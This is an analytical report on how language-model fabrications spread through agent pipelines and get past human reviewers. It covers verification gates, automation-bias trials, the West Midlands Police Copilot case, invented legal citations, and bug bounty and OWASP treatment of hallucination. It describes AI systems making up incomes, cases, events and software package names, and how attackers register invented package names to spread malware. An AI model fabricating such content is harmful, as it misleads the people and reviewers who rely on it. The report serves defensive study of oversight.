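Part of the decline is less worrying, because some errors were no longer there to detect. In a separate experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, the matching program found 96.8% of the altered values at the first stage but only 65.9% at the third. A later agent may have left a number out, or used it in a calculation that made it unrecognisable to the program. The falling detection rate includes both cases, but only an error that remains in some form can mislead a reader. At least one of the methods caught 244 of the 346 errors at all four stages, so most errors remained detectable throughout.

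The experiment with Gemini compared three versions of the chain. With no check, 60.7% of the injected errors survived into the final report. With a check after the last agent, 58.4% survived. With gates at all three handoffs that flagged false values and passed corrections to the next agent, 16.2% survived. Of 140 reports, 28 had none of the injected errors with the end check, compared with 96 with the gates. Singh and Pawar conclude that when verification happens matters more than whether it happens.

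This conclusion is too strong, because the end check could not correct errors or block reports, and such a check cannot reduce the number of errors that survive, wherever it is placed. The 2.3-point difference from the version with no check is probably variation between runs. In the benefits office, a check at the end could hold back the refusal letter.

The first experiment gives a rough idea of what a more powerful end check might do. The retrieval checker still found 67.1% of the errors at the last stage, so if it had blocked every report in which it found one, about 33% of the errors would have got through. In the experiment with gates, 23.1% of the errors passed all three gates. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models, but it suggests that the advantage of early gates is nearer to 10 percentage points than to 42. With early gates, the chain can also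 continue with the correct number, whereas a blocked report can't be used until someone repairs it. However, in 87 of the 266 cases that the gates caught, the next agent dropped the false value but did not insert the correct one.

The gates also had the advantage of comparing each number with reference values, which few offices could supply. A benefits office that already had every applicant's correct income would not need a model to extract it. Sometimes a substitute exists. The VA could have compared the extracted values with USASpending, and the benefits office can search a legible payslip for the number the model returned. If the payslip never arrived, a gate can only stop the case.

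The script inserted every error straight after the first stage, so the first gate was bound to look the most valuable. But if the writer invents a cause for a rise in costs, no earlier gate can catch it. Singh and Pawar also did not test changes below 5%, and their gates accepted any number within 2% of the reference. Such a gate would pass an income of 2,020 for someone who earns 1,990, even though this error changes the decision.

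The models were also old, with GPT-4o dating from 2024, and the choice of judge made a big difference. At the first stage, Llama 3 70B detected 51.4% of the errors, while the much newer Qwen3.5 detected 87.0%. Singh and Pawar argue that better models will still reach a ceiling, because nobody can recognise a plausible but wrong amount without the source. They are right about an applicant's income, but they did not measure how Qwen3.5 performs at the last stage. They projected their figure of 60–65% from the decline they found with GPT-4o.

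### The product formula

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for the share of errors that survive a chain with gates. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the shares of errors that each gate misses, then

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

The measured share was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to format changes, such as rounding, that cause the gates to miss some values.

Multiplying the three shares assumes that the gates fail independently, but all three used the same matching program and tended to miss the same errors. The first gate alone caught 75.4% of errors and the three together caught 76.9%, so the second and third added only 1.5 points. The remaining 23.1% passed every gate, more than twice the prediction. Fewer than 23.1% of errors survived in the final report because some that no gate had flagged dropped out of the text on their own.

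The second problem is how Singh and Pawar calculated the last gate's miss rate of 89.3%, which they cite as evidence that errors in finished prose are almost impossible to recover. They calculated it over all 346 errors, but only about 85 (24.6%) were still in the text at that stage. The gate flagged 37. If all 37 were among those 85, it caught about 44% of the errors it could have caught. The same calculation gives about 78% for the first gate and 74% for the second. On these figures, the detection rate falls only slightly when numbers become calculations but drops sharply when they become prose.

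### Chains that remove errors

A later model can also correct an earlier one. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original prompt and all the earlier answers. They split each answer into claims and scored the answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported content, using reference facts and a model judge. In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last.

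Factual accuracy fell as well, from 0.789 to 0.769. The analysis of individual claims helps explain how both could fall. Between successive models, 35.2% of the claims were corrected versions of earlier ones, 19.4% were weaker versions, and 7.3% had become worse. Another 11.4% disappeared, and 3.8% had been right before a later model spoiled or removed them. Deleting a claim improves the hallucination score even if the claim was true. This may be acceptable in an encyclopaedia article, but in a benefits file the deleted claim could be the one that qualifies the applicant.

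The main comparison has a design flaw. Each model's average exactly matches the average for one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The improvement could therefore reflect differences between the models rather than correction along the chain. A further test with six different orders partly answers this objection. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, worse than with Llama last but better than GPT-5.3's average of 0.418 in first place. Some of the improvement thus seems to come from the chain itself. Jamshidi and colleagues also list runs with injected errors in their design but give no results for them. Those results would have allowed a direct comparison with *The Hallucination Snowball*.

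Errors became rarer along the chain in both studies, even without gates, so the two disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ in what information the later models had. Any of the models in *Hallucination Cascade* could have learned about photosynthesis in training, so it could recognise a mistake in an earlier answer. Training doesn't teach a model what a particular applicant earned last month, so adding a second model to the benefits office would do little to correct a fabricated income unless that model also received the payslip. In Jamshidi and colleagues' comparison, a single model with retrieved documents had higher factual accuracy than the chain of three.

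### Tracing an error back to its source

When an applicant appeals, the office has to find the step that went wrong. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using 693 records of agents working on questions and tasks, averaging 7.6 steps each. In 443 of them, the agent reached a plausible but wrong answer. People marked the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer, and 13 models tried to identify that step.

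The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Tool-use errors, such as a missing call or a wrong argument, were the hardest to locate, and the five proprietary models averaged 11.6% accuracy on them. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on records of up to five steps to 23.9% on records of eleven or more.

These results probably understate how well models can diagnose ordinary failures. Liu and colleagues removed every case on which four model judges agreed, which excluded the easy ones. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier. The task is hard for people too, since the annotators initially agreed on the responsible step only 77.9% of the time.

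When three of the models examined the records one step at a time and stopped at the first error, their average accuracy at locating errors rose from 24.3% to 36.6%. This took nearly three times as much text and did not make them better at judging whether a record contained an error at all. An office can make finding an error much easier by storing the value at every handoff. ProPublica could explain the ceiling-lift decision because the tool had kept both the "not found" entries and the reason that followed them.

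### Where to place gates

A gate works best just before a step that makes the value harder to check. In the benefits office, that point is between the model and the rule, where a program or a person can still compare the number with the payslip. After the rule runs, the pipeline may carry only the word "refuse". The gate also has to stop any case in which the model reports that it found no income, or the office will repeat the mistake with the ceiling lifts.

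An early gate cannot catch errors that arise later. If another model drafts the refusal letter, the letter may include a reason that appears nowhere in the file, even though the income was correct. The office therefore needs a second gate that can hold the letter before it goes out. This matters more when the action is irreversible, because an appeal comes too late to help.

Singh and Pawar also recommend a check before a pipeline writes anything to permanent memory, since every later step that reads the entry will inherit any error in it. For the 310 applicants with a correct decision and a false income, this is the only gate that matters, unless the first one has already caught the false figure. Singh and Pawar recommend gates where parallel branches meet, too. If one model reads the payslip and another reads the bank statement, the natural place to check for a conflict is where the two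 incomes are combined.

The office could also pass along an image of the line the income came from, so that a late gate can make the same comparison as an early one. Singh and Pawar did not test such structured handoffs, but they acknowledge that these might prevent the information loss that their gates try to repair. A check across files would complement both the gates and the handoffs, because it can find the same figure in a thousand files, as at the VA, even when each file looks normal on its own.

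Putting gates everywhere would be a mistake, because false alarms accumulate. At the 5% rate assumed earlier, one gate wrongly flags 2,475 incomes a month, and three gates with independent errors would flag about 7,060. Gates that all use the same method will raise fewer separate false alarms, but they will also miss the same fabrications, as Singh and Pawar's gates did. A second gate is worth adding mainly when it uses different evidence from the first, such as the employer's payroll record instead of another reading of the same payslip.

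## Why human reviewers let fabrications through

In many pipelines, a person makes the final check. The benefits office could add this check by having a clerk approve every refusal before the letter goes out. To catch a made-up income, the clerk needs the payslip, enough time to compare it with the figure, the authority to stop the letter, and some reason to think the figure might be wrong.

Reviewers can easily end up without the source document they need to spot a fabrication. If a clerk's screen shows only "income 2,150, limit 2,000, refuse" and not the payslip, the clerk can check only that 2,150 is more than 2,000, which is the one part of the decision a computer does reliably. Similarly, doctors who used Nabla's transcription tool couldn't check a transcript against the recording once the tool had erased it. Reviewers also run short of time when managers assume they will mostly agree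 with the model. At the VA, some staff had only hours to review hundreds of contracts.

Reviewers can have the authority to overturn a decision and still find it hard to use. For example, a clerk might be able to accept a refusal with one click but have to write a paragraph to overturn it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort.

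A reason to doubt is the hardest of the four to supply, because a made-up figure of 2,150 looks exactly like a real one. The model reads 99 incomes in 100 correctly, so a clerk who checks every file will nearly always find nothing wrong and may conclude that checking is a waste of time. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review studies of how people handle false AI output and note that people seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. They also distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, since a clerk can doubt a figure and approve it anyway, or check it and miss the error.

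An unsure clerk could pass the file to a colleague, but AI advice seems to discourage this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice are less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI programs that look for flaws in software, defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag.

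A clerk makes an error of commission by signing a refusal because the model returned an income of 2,150, although the payslip on the same screen shows 1,200. Errors of omission become a greater danger once the office adds an automatic check, because the clerk may overlook problems it doesn't flag. The check described earlier gives the clerk reason to doubt the files it flags, but it also makes the others look safe, including the 100 with fabricated incomes that it misses.

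Experience gives reviewers only limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The simulated AI gave categories, not fluent text. Its error rate was also far higher than the 1% assumed for the benefits office, so a clerk there would have even less reason to be on guard.

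### Experiments with wrong answers from language models

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Assessors then scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

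This average includes the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the whole difference came from the other three, the loss on those was about 28 points. The comparison group had correct advice rather than no advice, so part of the difference may be help that the other group never received, and the trial can't separate this from the harm the bad advice did. It also can't measure the effect of the course, because every participant had taken it. It does show that 20 hours of training were not enough to make the errors harmless.

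In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP food benefits but do not decide the applications. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. A control group of 31 worked alone, a comparison that the trial with physicians lacks. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question, and the researchers set the share of correct suggestions at levels from 53% to 100%.

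On average, caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right, and those who had chatbot suggestions got 70%. Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53–73% of the time, raised accuracy by 8 percentage points.

The effect of a wrong suggestion is visible only when results are broken down by question. Gosciak and colleagues compared the groups on 35 questions that had appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers. The control group got 38% of these right, and a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by about 18 points. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, but accuracy on those fell from 75% to about 30%, even though most caseworkers could have answered them correctly without the chatbot.

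The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, which is almost zero. Haste does not seem to explain this, since caseworkers spent about as long on each question with suggestions (37 seconds) as without them (38 seconds). They also rejected good advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even with a chatbot that was always right. Making reviewers more suspicious in general would therefore be a poor remedy, because they would also reject more correct answers.

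The caseworkers had no policy manual to consult, so the experiment tested only how well people review output without the source. A clerk who can check the output against a legible payslip might do much better.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar pattern with reasoning puzzles in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 points higher than without the assistant when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. An office therefore can't identify doubtful files by asking its clerks how sure they are.

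### Warnings, ratings and sources

The easiest remedy is a general warning, but the evidence that it works is poor. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) had 186 medical students choose between two diagnoses in each of three ambiguous cases. The students then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. A randomly selected group also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

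The title claims slightly more than the trial supports. These students rarely followed the feedback, so a warning could make little difference. It might do more for people who trust the model. The students had also committed to a diagnosis before seeing the feedback, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that reduce over-reliance. This may help explain why so few of them changed their diagnosis. The benefits office could do the same by having the clerk enter the income from the payslip before the screen shows the model's figure.

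Some measures against over-reliance make people reject more advice without making them better at choosing which advice to reject. Blanchard and colleagues summarise an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated numbers from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting words the model was uncertain about, and giving advice that only implied the answer. Each measure reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but people generally did not get better at relying on the model only when it was right. In some conditions, they even became more confident after wrongly relying on the model or wrongly rejecting its advice.

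Warnings about a specific case look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

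So the true benefit could be small, and we can't tell from the trial which of the two additions produced it. In the benefits office, the rating models would also need the payslip, like any second model.

Showing people the source helps because it makes answers easy to check. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues review, people relied less on wrong answers when those answers cited sources. Explanations without sources made them rely more on right and wrong answers alike. Explanations did even worse in a study of 111 novice medical students by Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. A clerk is probably better off with an image of the pay line than with a paragraph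 on how the model arrived at 2,150.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant with citations on a real legal task. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, and reviewers have to check whether the creditor's documents meet each requirement. Reviewers with the assistant were 5.3 points more accurate and finished 24–34% faster than those without it. These gains can't be attributed entirely to the citations, because the comparison group had no assistant at all. Still, this is one of the few results in which review became both faster and more accurate.

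Pay and feedback also help people reject faulty advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the participants earned a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the rejection rate for faulty advice from 20% to 42%, so participants still followed more than half of it. An office would also struggle to give immediate feedback, because nobody knows the right answer when the clerk approves the file. The office could add files with known errors to the queue and tell clerks afterwards which ones they missed.

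### The football match that never took place

West Midlands Police had access to the sources and the authority to reject a false claim, but one of the force's reports still included a fabricated football match. The force was preparing for a match in Birmingham on 6 November 2025 between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The city council's safety advisory group, which relied heavily on the police, advised that the visiting fans should receive no tickets.

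Two inquiries reconstructed what happened. Cooke's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) gave the preliminary findings of the police inspectorate for England and Wales. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee published *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) a month later.

| Date in October 2025 | What happened | Errors in the police evidence |
|---|---|---|
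| 7 October | Police brief the advisory group orally | One discrepancy, about burned flags |
| 10 October | A police commander writes to the group's chair | False or exaggerated claims about disorder in Amsterdam, with some of the letter's material from an AI search |
| 16 October | Police brief the group again, and it advises the ban | None of the errors in the letter |
| 24 October | The group considers the ban again, with a written police report | Errors from the letter, several new ones and the invented match |

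The invented match was between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United in November 2023. A member of the force told the inspectors that it came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The advisory group had advised the ban eight days before the match appeared in the report, although people often say that the match caused the ban.

AI did play some part in the ban. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam, where Maccabi fans had been involved in disorder in 2024, came from a Copilot query. Material from an AI search was already in the letter of 10 October, six days before the ban. The police did not repeat the letter's errors in the briefing on 16 October, but Cooke points out that the commanders would have had the false information in mind when they made their recommendation.

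It is unclear how much difference the AI material made. The force already preferred to exclude the fans before it sent the letter, since the group's chair had asked on 9 October for a clearer rationale. It also had genuine intelligence, including calls for some local people to "arm themselves" before the match. The AI material may have strengthened a case the police were already making.

The report of 24 October still mattered because the government had made clear that it wanted other options explored, and the chair intended the report to support "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The group therefore had a second chance to find the errors, but the new report contained more than the letter. For example, it stated that Maccabi fans had thrown innocent people into a river. Dutch police told the inspectors that the person in the water was a Maccabi supporter, apparently thrown into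 a canal by a pro-Palestinian group. Official Dutch reports, which West Midlands Police had reviewed, confirmed this.

Some errors came from people rather than a machine. The report said 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, a figure the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". Dutch police said the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Nobody could check what they had said at the original meeting, because the force had not recorded it and the officer who took notes had thrown them away.

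Cooke and the committee both concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information more readily when it fits existing beliefs, had influenced the force. The false claims about Amsterdam made Maccabi fans look more dangerous than they had been, and officers who already saw the fans as an unusual threat had little reason to question them. Someone would probably have rechecked the Dutch reports if the claim had been that the fans behaved perfectly.

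The force's intelligence unit should have validated the material, but some of the information in the report never passed through the unit, and the intelligence commander took no part in writing it. Cooke found that as a result the force "didn't properly validate all the material". Whoever used Copilot did so without authorisation, and the chief constable did not know about it at first. He told the committee in December that the invented match came from "social media scraping" and in January that it came from a Google search, then corrected this in a letter a few days later. Readers of the report had no way of knowing that part of it came from AI and needed extra scrutiny.

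The advisory group was meant to be another check, but the committee found that the group had not challenged the police enough, even though the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. It had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards. The committee attributed this partly to the group's reluctance to second-guess its partners, and said such groups are not equipped to challenge the evidence in politically sensitive cases. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), said it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member.

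### A court order that cited invented cases

Lawyers have submitted many invented cases to courts, even though a judge can look up a cited case in minutes and is free to reject it. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. The court or the other side usually notices the false citation before a judge relies on it.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case in the US state of Georgia, a trial judge issued an order without noticing that two of the cases it relied on did not exist. The order, which the husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted, denied the wife's request to reopen the case. American judges commonly sign orders drafted by a party's lawyer, which makes them reviewers of someone else's text. The wife pointed out the false cases on appeal, and the husband's lawyer responded with a brief that cited more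 false cases. The Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and sent the case back to the trial court. It suspected that AI had produced the citations but could not be certain.

The trial judge had the authority to refuse the draft order and could have checked the cases it cited, but apparently saw no reason to doubt them. The wife had reason to check because the order went against her, and her side could look up the cases because the order named them. A refused benefits applicant can check the income figure only if the letter states it.

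## How fabrication differs from a security vulnerability

A security vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker can exploit. Suppose the benefits office's website has a flaw that lets a visitor open another applicant's payslips by changing a number in the web address. A researcher can demonstrate the flaw in a minute, and a programmer can remove it by adding a check on the visitor's identity. A model that makes up an applicant's income can harm that applicant just as badly, but it can do so without anyone attacking the office, and there may be no faulty line of code to correct.

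The table compares the website flaw with an income of 2,150 dollars that the model made up because a payslip never arrived.

| Question | Website flaw | Made-up income |
|---|---|---|
| Does the harm need an adversary? | Usually, since someone has to go looking for other people's files | No |
| What triggers the failure? | An altered web address | An ordinary upload that fails |
| Can someone reproduce it? | Yes, the same address opens the same file every time | Partly, since a second run may return 1,800 or "not found" |
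| Can anyone list the instances? | Yes, as one entry for one flaw | Only by comparing every income with the documents |
| Does a discrete fix exist? | Yes, the identity check | Not in the model, though the office can stop empty files from reaching it |
| Who notices and reports it? | A security researcher, perhaps for a reward | The applicant, if anyone, through an appeal |

In real cases, though, the failure can be reproducible even when the fabricated value changes. If GPT-5.2 behaved in the benefits office as it did in the missing-image tests with strict output requirements, a clerk who resubmitted an empty file ten times would get an income figure most of the time, though perhaps a different one each time.

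Some causes of fabrication can be fixed individually, as a security vulnerability can. If upload software drops pages, for example, a programmer can repair it, and the fabrications caused by the missing pages will stop. But the programmer can't remove the model's tendency to fill gaps, so the next unforeseen fault will produce new fabrications.

Security specialists aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and data. A made-up income is arguably a failure of integrity because it makes the applicant's record wrong, but security controls mostly protect integrity by preventing unauthorised changes. The office has authorised the model to fill in the income field, so the access log would look normal.

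### What bug bounties pay for

OpenAI's bug bounty programme paid outsiders $200 to $6,500 for reporting a typical security vulnerability in its products and up to $20,000 for the most serious. As of July 2024, its rules excluded hallucinations. OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It directed such reports to a separate form, and its researchers could use them to improve the model. A report about the content of a model's answer could earn a reward only if that content also had a security impact that OpenAI could verify directly.

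The rules' examples of hallucination are narrower than the word suggests. In one, the model outputs fake secrets, and in another it simulates a computer running code. An inexperienced bounty hunter could mistake either for a real breach, so the examples were probably included partly to keep out false reports.

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each known flaw its own number. OpenAI (2025) excludes "model hallucinations" from its policy on assigning these numbers, although it mentions them in the same sentence as "AI model safety vulnerabilities". A problem's absence from the catalogue does little by itself to show that it isn't a security vulnerability, because OpenAI generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its own servers either.

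In March 2026 OpenAI added a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of an attacker's text hijacking a user's agent if the behaviour can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. OpenAI may also pay for flaws outside the listed categories, case by case, if the researcher identifies a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

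The 50% threshold applies only to hijacks, but it is a useful comparison. A fabrication that affects 1% of files at random would fall far short of the threshold and still cause 500 errors a month in the benefits office. The failure with empty files might meet it. A report about that failure could still be unsuccessful, because the obvious remedy is to reject empty files before the model receives them, which would change the office's software rather than OpenAI's model.

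The new programme also has a category for potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's own agents if the harm is plausible and material, with no mention of an attacker. An agent that made up a bank account number and sent money to it might qualify. An office that built its own pipeline on an OpenAI model probably couldn't use this category, because it covers only OpenAI's agentic products.

Google also directs reports of hallucinations away from its bug bounty programmes. Google (2023) excluded hallucinations and factual errors in a user's own session, for which its products already had a reporting channel. The company launched a dedicated AI bounty programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google said a reward programme was not the right format for content-related issues and asked people to report them inside the product,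 with details of the model and the context. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists hallucinations among the issues the programme does not cover. The top standard reward, $20,000, is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product.

A company can exclude fabrication from its bug bounty and still work to reduce it. OpenAI, for example, tests its models for fabrication and has trained against it. Bounties are good for finding rare flaws that the company has overlooked. Anyone can get a chatbot to state something false, so paying for each example would be very expensive and mostly turn up problems the company already knows about. The rules also do not show that fabrication is less harmful than the flaws they cover, and a feedback form does not prove that anyone acts on what people send.

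The exclusion leaves a practical gap. Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of AI vulnerabilities before the new programme began, so skilled outsiders have a reason to look for them. Nobody pays a refused applicant to find out why the income in the letter is wrong, and the applicant can't inspect the pipeline. The benefits office has to investigate such errors itself, for example by sending every appeal about a wrong figure to the model's maintainers as well as the appeals staff.

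### How NIST and OWASP classify fabrication

NIST's profile of generative AI lists confabulation and information security as separate risks. In a footnote, NIST suggests an optional grouping of its twelve risks that puts confabulation under malfunction and information security under misuse by people, though it adds that some risks belong in more than one category. The information security entry covers attackers who use AI and attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with training data. NIST lists the quality "secure and resilient" for information security but not for confabulation.

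The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), however, treats fabrication as a vulnerability. OWASP is a nonprofit whose lists of common software risks many security teams use as a starting point. An early version of its list for language-model applications included *LLM09: Overreliance*, an entry about people or systems that trust false output without checking it. In the 2025 edition, OWASP replaced this entry with *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, calling misinformation "a core vulnerability" and naming hallucination as a major cause.

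That entry gives two scenarios. In one, attackers exploit software packages that coding assistants invent. In the other, a company's inaccurate medical diagnosis chatbot harms patients, and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP says the second scenario needs no attacker. It therefore uses "vulnerability" for any weakness that can cause serious harm, which is broader than the definition used here, so some of the disagreement with OpenAI and NIST is about what the word means.

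The rest concerns priorities, on which OWASP has new evidence. For the 2026 edition, published in August (OWASP, 2026), the project checked its members' votes against records of real incidents. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of the 7,714 incidents, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

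Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by another security company, says that practitioners had ranked it near the bottom, while it ranked near the top by recorded incidents. No other risk had as wide a gap between the two rankings. The new edition's definition of misinformation also clearly includes the benefits office. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it covers unsupported information credible enough to influence a human decision, an "automated workflow" or an agent's action.

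The incident count is weaker evidence than it looks. Prompt injection, in which text fed to a model changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes its low incident count to companies' efforts to prevent it. The count also depends on the choice of databases, since a database of AI harms will include errors that involve no attacker, which a vulnerability database would leave out. The count does suggest that security teams underestimate false output, but an office can't use it to estimate how often its own model fabricates.

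Listing fabrication as a security risk is useful in practice because security teams already have budgets, on-call staff and procedures for incidents, and an office may have nobody else whose job is to investigate a strange output. Some of OWASP's advice also suits the benefits office, such as grounding outputs in authoritative sources and verifying claims before acting on them.

OWASP's central advice to developers is less helpful here. It tells them to assume that someone will fool the model and to limit the damage it can then do. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of a whole database, "you've turned a breach into a log entry." The model in the benefits office already handles one record at a time and can only return a number. Tighter permissions would not help, because the harm comes from returning that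 number, which is the one thing the office needs the model to do.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, had a different objection. He warned that security professionals would respond to the advice by adding approval steps, and argued that they should instead find failures quickly and trace their causes. This approach fits fabrication better, although a system that decides benefits also needs a way to stop an error before a family is sent a refusal letter.

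### Invented software packages

Programmers build on packages, ready-made code that they download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Usually the installation fails with an error message and the programmer loses a few minutes. But if an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation may succeed and bring in malicious code.

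Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent software packages when writing code. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and collected 2.23 million package recommendations, of which 19.7% were for packages that did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The invented recommendations included 205,474 different names.

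When the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each ten more times, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did. An attacker has little use for a name that appears once, so the repeated names pose most of the risk. Reproducibility also can't separate vulnerabilities from fabrications, since the repeated names would easily pass the 50% threshold that OpenAI sets for hijacks.

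The rates have since fallen for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and found that 3.6–5.0% of package mentions were invented. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was in the same range as the others. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Churilov did not test agents that look packages up before recommending them, and such lookups could eliminate the problem.

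Churilov could list the fabrications because the registries show which packages exist, but the list still needed correcting. Earlier versions of the paper reported 127 shared names and higher rates because they used package lists from 2025, which lacked some newer packages, and counted correct code as wrong when a package's name differed from the name programmers use in their code. Checking the live registries and removing such cases lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

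Some fixes are discrete, and the most direct ones are outside the model. A registry can block particular names from being registered. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its existing rules already blocked many of the names on the earlier list but left 41 open. Changes on the model's side have had mixed results. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), giving models retrieved information cut the average package hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%, while another technique, DoLa, raised it to 32.3%.

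*PackMonitor* (2026) goes further. It monitors output while the model writes, and its title claims "zero package hallucinations." This is plausible for package names, because a registry lists every existing name and software can block all others. If true, the claim would contradict OpenAI's general statement that such issues have no direct fix, at least for this type of output. The benefits office can't use the same method, because there is no list of valid incomes that would exclude 2,150.

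As Spracklen and colleagues point out, checking names against a list of existing packages also fails once an attacker registers an invented name, because the registry then contains it. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) therefore also counts a package as hallucinated if someone first registered it after the model's training data ended, so an invented name remains a fabrication even after the package exists. But this definition would also count a genuine new package as hallucinated if a model had found it through a web search.

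Attackers don't seem to have exploited invented package names much so far. Of the 2,282 that Churilov followed, 25 had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Churilov doesn't infer intent from the other registrations, because researchers and defenders also reserve names. The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

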